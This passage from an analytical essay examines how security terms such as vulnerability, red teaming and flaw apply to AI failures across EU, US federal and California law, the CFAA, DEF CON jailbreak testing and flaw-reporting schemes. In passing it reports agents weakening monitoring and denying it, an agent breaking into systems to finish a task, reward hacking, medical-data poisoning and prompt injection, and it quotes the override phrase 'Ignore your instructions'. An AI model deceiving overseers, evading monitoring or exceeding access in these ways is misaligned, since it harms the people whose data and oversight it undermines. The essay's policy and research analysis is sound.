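The last case shows how a connotation, here malice, can become a legal condition. Patients need protection when an agent steals data from a hospital's software, whether or not anyone meant harm. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, even without malice, but only those in their own development, production or maintenance, such as tampering with their updates. A break-in at one customer might not fall under either duty, though manufacturers may still report it voluntarily.

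*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the European term with the American "known exploited vulnerabilities", a list that CISA maintains. CISA's criteria are harder for model failures to meet. A flaw needs a CVE identifier, a clear remedy, and evidence that someone ran malicious code without permission. A prompt injection in plain English may involve no malicious code in the usual sense, and often has neither an identifier nor a complete remedy.

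The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects authorities to look to it. No public decision has yet applied the definition to a language model, so misclassification remains a risk, though nobody has shown that it has caused harm.

### What Washington and California put together

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. Misuse would be the most familiar of these to a security engineer. Under the order's definition, a tester who noticed that a model ranked women's job applications lower had found a flaw or vulnerability, and so had a tester who extracted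 a password.

The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how those models performed in red-team tests. Its broad definition of red-teaming helped because a company could not withhold a result by arguing that it wasn't a security matter, but it also let companies run very different tests under the same name. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had completed a permanent reporting rule, so it is hard to tell whether the definition changed what officials learned or did.

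The revoked executive order's wording remains in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which describes AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities such as "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". By adding *inaccurate*, NIST extended the definition to false statements, which the same document calls confabulation.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, published in March 2025, is stricter because it covers only what attackers do. It classifies attacks on generative models by four goals. Three correspond closely to the traditional security properties: making a system unavailable, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. The fourth, "misuse enablement", means getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on it, for example to obtain harmful text.

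NIST's taxonomy includes jailbreaks, which CVSS severity scores do not cover. It also separates direct prompting attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through something the model reads. The taxonomy has no category for a model that tells an honest parent to give a child ten times the correct dose, although a red team working from the 2024 guidance could report that failure. Both the taxonomy and the guidance are voluntary. Two teams at one company could keep different lists of failures if each followed a different document, but there is no documented case of this doing harm.

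California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, the term covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
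2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident includes both a security breach, in its first category, and what alignment researchers call scheming, in its fourth. It also excludes harms that a safety engineer would expect it to cover. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a medicine and a child died, the death would not qualify, because the developer had not lost control of the model and a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Theft of the model's weights would not qualify either if nobody was hurt.

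The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fall outside the first three kinds, since nobody has reported an injury. OpenAI's October cases, in which agents weakened monitoring and one denied it, come closer to the fourth. Whether they meet it depends on the meaning of "deceives" and "materially greater". A company's duty to report could easily depend on these terms, but outsiders can't tell whether it ever has, because the law keeps the reports out of public records. The state is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

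### Is tricking a model a computer crime?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its central offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The Act covers nearly any computer on the internet. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats it as a cautionary example of sweeping legislation, because Congress was thinking of technically skilled criminals breaking into data files, and later amendments broadened the law far beyond that.

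For years, American courts disagreed about whether it was a crime for people with permission to use a computer to use it for a forbidden purpose. In some parts of the country, breaking a website's terms of service could be an offence. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had used his valid access to a police database to look up information to sell. The Court held that this was not "exceeding authorized access", which happens only when a user gets information from areas of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court described this test as asking whether the gates are up or down.

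A man's felony conviction depended on the definition in this case, so its effect is the most clearly documented of any definition discussed here. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* adds that the Act's open-ended wording had made it a tool against journalists, researchers and business competitors. The same wording now applies to language models, although none of these events involved them.

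Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, apply the ruling to prompt injection, a term they use to include what others call jailbreaking. Liability is fairly clear if the attacker has no permission to use the model at all, for example because they bypassed a login. Most attackers have an account, so their liability depends on what counts as an area of a language model. Albert and colleagues find two readings of the ruling.

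On the first reading, a user has to *enter* a forbidden area. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal private training data has only typed in the box they are allowed to use, so they have acted dishonestly but haven't broken in. On the second reading, the user only has to *obtain* information from a forbidden area, by any means. The training data or the system prompt might be such an area, and a safety filter might be the gate.

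Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but uncertain. They also suggest that liability would widen if a model is just a powerful database with no separate areas. That is doubtful, because a user who is allowed into the only area has no forbidden area to enter. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes a narrower view of the law, in which someone who may lawfully access a site commits a violation only by hacking to gain further access, not by misusing the site. This view fits the outcome of *Van Buren* better, since the officer also obtained information for a purpose he knew was forbidden, but it doesn't settle whether a clever prompt is misuse or hacking.

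Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could affect whether a judge considers it a crime, because legal scholarship treats SQL injection as unauthorised access, as Albert and colleagues note. A judge who instead compared it to a confused deputy, or to a persuasive liar, might not see a crime. No court has yet had to choose between these comparisons.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a second offence, intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. It applies to authorised users as well as outsiders. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. This leaves out confidentiality, the other part of the usual security triad, and courts have generally held that merely revealing information isn't damage. Getting a chatbot to disclose its system prompt would therefore probably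 not count as damage, but corrupting the answers other customers received or putting the service out of action with a prompt probably would.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to fit into the law because the victim's own assistant opens the web page containing the hidden text. The person who gains access is therefore an innocent user who did not intend to. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the victim as a tool, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory that a court might reject. The attack that best fits the older meaning of *attack* may thus be harder to prosecute than a prompt that a curious customer types into a chatbot.

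### What this means for testers

Good intentions are no defence to the central offence, because a tester who deliberately gets unauthorised access has acted intentionally even if the aim was to help. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) confirms that the CFAA has no exemption for research, and calls its application to attacks on AI an open question. Testers are safest if they work on their own copy of a model or have the owner's permission. Calling the work "red teaming" does not protect them.

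The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could reverse it. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was defending itself in the newspaper's copyright suit, not suing under the CFAA, but the claim shows that a company may describe unwelcome prompting as hacking when that helps its case.

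More than 350 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking for legal protection for AI testing. Albert and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that legal risk discourages security researchers in general. Together, this is fair evidence that the unclear law worries people and may deter some tests, but it does not include a documented prosecution for prompting a model or a count of the tests deterred.

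A tester in court might also invoke free speech. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to use the CFAA to stop students from giving a talk on how to ride the subway free, arguing that the talk would transmit harmful information. The judge thought this reading of the law too broad, but the case settled without a ruling. Albert and colleagues doubt that liability for typing a plain English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive a constitutional challenge, and they recommend that Congress protect good-faith research by statute. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes a smaller step by encouraging member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting such researchers.

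### Who intends an agent's break-in?

Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare break-in unintended, but American criminal law has a more exact test of intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes a person or company that *intentionally* gains unauthorised access, which courts take to mean that the access was the defendant's conscious objective. A company that asked for a report on medical spending did not have that objective. The agent arguably did, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a crime.

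Other legal routes run into the same difficulty. One version of the damage offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Prosecutors could charge the company with aiding and abetting. According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that charge requires that someone else committed a crime and that the company had a specific intent to help them. Here, there may be no such person. A victim can sue under the CFAA only if the defendant has violated it, and the Act rules out claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim might be more likely to succeed.

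The legal position could change as incidents accumulate. A company that keeps running the same kind of agent after several break-ins can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable. Repeated incidents would help to prove recklessness or negligence more than intent, however, because a company can foresee a result without aiming for it. No American court seems to have decided such a case, and Australian law will govern the Medicare breach.

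SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so nobody has to decide whether the model intended anything. This works for a reporting duty, which exists to inform the government. Using the same definition to convict a company would be much harder to justify, because the company would be answering for an intention that no human had.

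### One word for safety and security

German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, and Chinese uses *anquan*. Official texts that exist in English as well show how translators divide a single word into two:

| Text | English | German or Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 1, on what the Act protects | "health, safety" | "Gesundheit, Sicherheit" |
| AI Act, Article 2, on what it exempts | "national security" | "nationale Sicherheit" |
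| Title of a Chinese framework of 2024 | "AI Safety Governance Framework" | "Rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia" |
| Subject of the Chinese committee that published it | "Cybersecurity" | "wangluo anquan" |

The German version of the AI Act uses *Sicherheit* for both safety, which the law protects, and security, which is part of the reason it exempts military and intelligence systems. German readers can tell which is meant from the adjective. German also has more specific terms, such as *Cybersicherheit*, which Article 15 uses, and *Sicherung*, which German nuclear engineers use for protection against sabotage. All the official language versions of an EU law have equal force, so a court that found the German unclear could compare it with the English.

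The Chinese title is easier to misread because an English reader who sees "AI Safety" may expect accidents or loss of control, but the framework, which came from a cybersecurity committee, also covers adversarial attacks and data leaks. Two governments could sign a statement on AI *anquan* with different priorities in mind, and each could quote its own version accurately. But there is no documented case in which the translation of either word changed the outcome of an AI agreement or law, and negotiators who know about the problem can list the risks they mean.

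## Should the borrowed words be kept, redefined or replaced?

People who sort reports of AI failures need short labels, while negotiators who share no word for safety can list the risks they mean. For these labels, researchers and companies have tried keeping the borrowed words, defining them more strictly and replacing them, and each approach has a drawback.

### Keeping the words

The best reason to keep *vulnerability* is that many institutions already have procedures for handling what the word describes. Over about thirty years, security researchers and software companies have developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells a company about a flaw privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving such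 reports, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt the practice. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite research in *FLARE-AI* showing that disclosure led companies to release patches much sooner.

A researcher who finds that a hospital's AI assistant leaks email can already use this system. The view that supports doing so, as Piao and colleagues describe it, is that a command that leaks sensitive data exploits a vulnerability, whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection.

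Calling the work *security* research may also protect the researcher from prosecution. Someone who makes an assistant leak email can rely on the Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research more confidently than someone who tests whether the assistant gives women worse advice.

The main drawback of keeping the words is that people may apply ideas about ordinary software where they don't fit. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) tested a classification of failures on the people who would use it, and frequently saw software developers and lawyers match machine learning failures to traditional attacks such as data theft. This is direct evidence of misunderstanding, though the paper gives no count of these cases and no example of a bad decision that followed.

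The comparison with traditional attacks can mislead a lawyer who looks for a broken access rule. Seven of the eleven kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues list break no such rule in the usual technical sense. To copy a model, for example, an attacker may only need to send it many permitted questions and train another model on the answers.

### Can people cooperate without agreeing on a definition?

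A loose word may be useful. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term *boundary object* for something that several groups recognise as the same thing but use in different ways. The groups share a loose definition of it, and each group uses a strict definition in its own work. Star and Griesemer had studied a zoology museum in California where amateur collectors and professional biologists worked with the same specimens and maps.

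A CVE record fits this description well. A hospital uses it to decide whether to upgrade, a programmer to track a repair and a researcher to claim credit, and all of them know they are discussing the same flaw. *Red teaming* fits less well because, although different groups use it in different ways, many organisations never settle on a strict meaning of their own. *Trusted* doesn't fit at all, because security engineers and AI control researchers can use it for nearly opposite judgements about the same model. Star and Griesemer's examples were mostly things people could point to, and a shared record may help cooperation more than a shared word does.

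The historian Peter Galison used the term *trading zone* for a place where groups cooperate even though they disagree about what they are exchanging. His examples included the physicists and engineers who developed radar. These groups agree on rules of exchange and gradually develop a simplified common language, as traders develop a pidgin.

In August 2024, 495 people at the hacker conference DEF CON looked for problems in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a security engineer who submitted several prompts, each of which jailbroke the model. One working exploit counts as a finding in ordinary security work, but the judges rejected his reports because everyone expects a language model to fail sometimes, and they wanted evidence of a systematic problem.

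The two sides settled on prices before they agreed on what a jailbreak proved. The judges at first paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. By the end of the first day they had so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them. The engineer was frustrated, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he left with $2,350.

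This is a good example of a trading zone, but it depended on people being in the same room. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if the judges couldn't have talked to participants and sorted out problems case by case. Readers of a statute or a CVE record can rarely resolve problems this way.

### Redefining the words by intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted developers, lawyers and policymakers to have a common vocabulary, so they divided failures by intent. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system. In one of their examples, researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset, making up 8% of it, and changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by about 75% for half the patients. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". For instance, a program that had learned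 to avoid lava in a simulation stopped avoiding it when researchers moved it slightly.

The researchers report that Microsoft used the classification to change how the whole company develops software. Engineers who build machine learning systems now have a threat model to work through before release, and security incident responders have a standard way to classify machine learning vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence that a vocabulary can change what an organisation does, but two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and the paper describes the change without measuring its results. The half of the classification that covers unintentional failures seems to have had less effect, since both new procedures deal with threats and vulnerabilities.

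The scheme spread beyond Microsoft. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites it and gives several of the same examples of unintentional failure, such as reward hacking (exploiting a reward).

Failures are hard to sort by intent because the person reporting one often doesn't know whether anyone caused it. A nurse who sees a wrong dose can't tell whether someone poisoned the training data or the model made a mistake. A failure can also move from one category to the other, as when an attacker registers a package name that a model invented. When an AI agent breaks into a website to finish its task, there is no human adversary behind it, but few people would call the result "formally correct".

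The list of unintentional failures has also aged. It has six entries, and neither biased answers nor false statements is among them.

A more flexible approach is to leave the words alone and require every report to state the adversary, the harm and the affected party. For the chatbot that gives a parent ten times the right dose of paracetamol, the report might say:

- **Adversary:** none known
- **Harm:** a possible fatal overdose
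- **Affected party:** a child, who never used the chatbot

If a stranger had caused the answer by hiding instructions in a web page, only the first line would change, so a reader could see at once that the child faced the same danger. Qi and colleagues argue for similar clarity in policy, where they want anyone managing AI risk to explicitly include both safety and security objectives, whatever definitions they prefer.

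The three statements take longer to write than a label, and people in a hurry may enter "none known" without looking for an adversary. A company could also keep its old habits by discarding every report that names no adversary.

### Replacing them with "flaw"

Cattell and colleagues propose *flaw* for unexpected behaviour that is "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The word doesn't suggest an enemy, as *attack* does, or an illness, as *hallucination* does. It covers security and non-security problems alike, and they designed a process for reporting both:

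1. The reporter identifies the system and submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have given. The report says whether the error is a one-off or systematic, and how it contradicts the model card, a document that describes what the model is for and what its limits are.
2. The company checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The company decides whether the behaviour violates the model card.
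4. If the company rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the company's confidential data.
5. If the company accepts it, the samples go into a set of tests that will show whether the flaw returns in later versions.

The right to appeal is an improvement on leaving the decision to the company, but the panel may need some statistics. Suppose a model card states that 99.9% of dosing answers are correct, and a tester asks 1,000 randomly chosen dosing questions. A model with that accuracy would still make two or more errors in about 26% of such tests, so two errors are weak evidence of a flaw. It would make four or more in only about 2% of them, so four errors are fairly good evidence. This works only if the tester reports every question, including those the model answered correctly. At DEF CON, the organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply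 for this reason.

The definition has a serious drawback, because a company can remove a flaw by changing the model card. A policy researcher at DEF CON showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although its card implied that it was suitable for such work. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be true of lawyers who read model cards, but the change did not make the model more accurate. A company could respond to the paracetamol report in the same way, even though parents would still ask the model about doses.

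Cattell and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest that a use should count as within a model's scope once enough people have adopted it, regardless of what the model card says, but they don't specify how many people are enough.

The DEF CON event also suggests that a new word does not quickly change what people look for. The organisers asked for flaws of any kind, but most of the 200 reports were about getting past the model's safeguards. Hackers may have chosen what they knew how to do, and doctors might have reported different flaws.

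### Who uses "flaw", and what do they mean by it?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argued for a better system of reporting by outsiders. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws. They had compared 12 existing systems and found that one form had 7 fields and another had 53. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models might have to fill in several forms, and recipients rarely passed reports on. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to many organisations. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement in which recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its models.

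The form first screens out child sexual abuse material, which reporters may commit a crime by sending, and directs them to the proper authorities. It then sorts the remaining reports by two questions:

| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | Nobody with bad intent could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has already happened** | Security incident report | Real-world incident report |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability report | Hazard report |

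*Flaw* therefore replaces the borrowed words only at the start of the form, and the older terms return once the form has sorted the report. This is sensible because the specialists who receive reports already know those terms. It is also easier to say whether someone *could* misuse a flaw than whether someone did.

The meaning of *flaw* has already begun to change, even between two papers that Avijit Ghosh helped write. Cattell and colleagues tie it to the model's stated purpose, whereas Longpre and colleagues later define it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy". A model with a nearly empty model card could have few flaws under the older definition and many under the newer one. Longpre and colleagues also define *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, noting only that safety engineers use the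 first term and security professionals the second. Researchers who tried an early version of the form noticed that its instructions sometimes used "vulnerability" where the rest used "flaw".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and MITRE helped to develop FLARE-AI, as did CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports. Several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. Nobody has yet measured its effects, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner.

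### Does deliberate renaming work?

Road safety campaigners have spent decades trying to replace *accident* with *crash* because they say *accident* makes preventable deaths sound like bad luck. In 2001 the publisher of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, banned *accident* as a word for injuries. The BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013), by one of the two editors who announced the ban, describes a "storm of criticism" from readers and says many editors neglected the ban. The journal didn't always follow its own rule, and in *An accident?* Bruggen complained of finding "lots of them" in one of its editorials.

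Other institutions followed slowly. The New York police decided in 2013 to stop using the word "accident" in official reports. Three years later the Associated Press, whose style guide many American journalists follow, advised caution in using it. Streetsblog California's *Associated Press Cautions Journalists That Crashes Aren't Always Accidents* (2016) objected that reporters could still write "accident" until an investigation had established whether anyone was negligent. Caltrans (2025), California's transport department, was still publishing a flyer explaining why people should say "crash".

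In the best-known experiment on the words *accident* and *crash*, 999 people each read one of three accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*. The first resembled ordinary news coverage and called the event an accident. The second called it a crash, made the driver the subject of the sentences, and avoided phrases such as "struck by a car". BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023) reports that the focus on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Because the researchers changed the noun and the grammar together, the word *crash* may have contributed much of that effect or none of it.

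The third account added crash statistics and a description of the road. Its readers blamed the road more and the pedestrian less, and were more likely to support lower speed limits and safer street design, according to Hannigan (2021) in *Research*, an article from Rutgers University. By analogy, a bug report that states who could be hurt may influence an engineer more than one that only replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw".

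However, a single word can make some difference. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes a 1974 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of collisions and asked how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged 40 miles per hour when the researchers asked about cars that "smashed" into each other, and 34 when they asked about cars that "hit" each other. The experiment measured guesses about speed, so it doesn't show what a public campaign can achieve.

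For years, security researchers used the term *responsible disclosure* for reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Many disliked the implication that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible, and in 2010 Microsoft began promoting *coordinated* disclosure instead. The new term is now standard in official policy, but the old one is still in use. The study by Piao and colleagues has "Responsible Disclosure Policies" in its title, and even Cattell and colleagues, who put "Coordinated" in theirs, use the older phrase in places. The change evidently removed an insult from official documents, but there seems to be no study of whether it also made companies or researchers behave differently.

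### The same two reports under each approach

Suppose a tester gives a hospital's chatbot 1,000 descriptions of chest pain, identical except that half are from men and half from women. The chatbot advises 80% of the men to go to hospital at once, but only 70% of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A second tester finds that hidden text in a stranger's email can make the hospital's email assistant send patients' messages to the stranger. No patient has come to harm yet in either case.

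| Approach | Biased answer | Leaked email |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the words** | The developer's security team closes the report because nobody broke in, or forwards it to a feedback inbox | The security team reproduces the leak, rates its severity and limits what the assistant can send. It may pay the tester and publish a CVE record |
| **Sort by intent** | A product or safety team receives it as an unintentional failure, but has to choose a category because the 2019 list has none for bias | Staff who respond to security incidents receive it as an intentional failure |
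| **State adversary, harm and affected party** | The report names delayed treatment and female patients, so it goes to whoever is responsible for clinical safety, who assesses the risk and can restrict the chatbot's advice | The security team receives it, and so do the hospital's privacy staff, because the report names the patients |
| **Report a flaw** | The developer and a public incident database receive a hazard report. The developer may dispute the statistics, and the tester can appeal if there is a panel | The developer and CERT receive a vulnerability report, and CERT can alert other companies whose assistants have the same problem |

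A report of the leaked email reaches a security team whether the borrowed words are kept, redefined or replaced, so the choice matters little in this case. Even a company that excludes prompt injection would probably accept the report if the tester called the result unauthorised access to data. Piao and colleagues found that this is among the failures companies most consistently place in scope.

The approach could affect whether anyone investigates the biased answer at all. That makes a combination attractive. The form that outsiders see would use *flaw*, every report would include the three statements, and the specialists who receive the reports would use *vulnerability* and *hazard*. The security team would lose nothing it has now. The chest pain report would no longer need to involve an attacker to get past the first reader, but the developer would still have to appoint someone to receive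 hazard reports and give that person the authority to change the chatbot.
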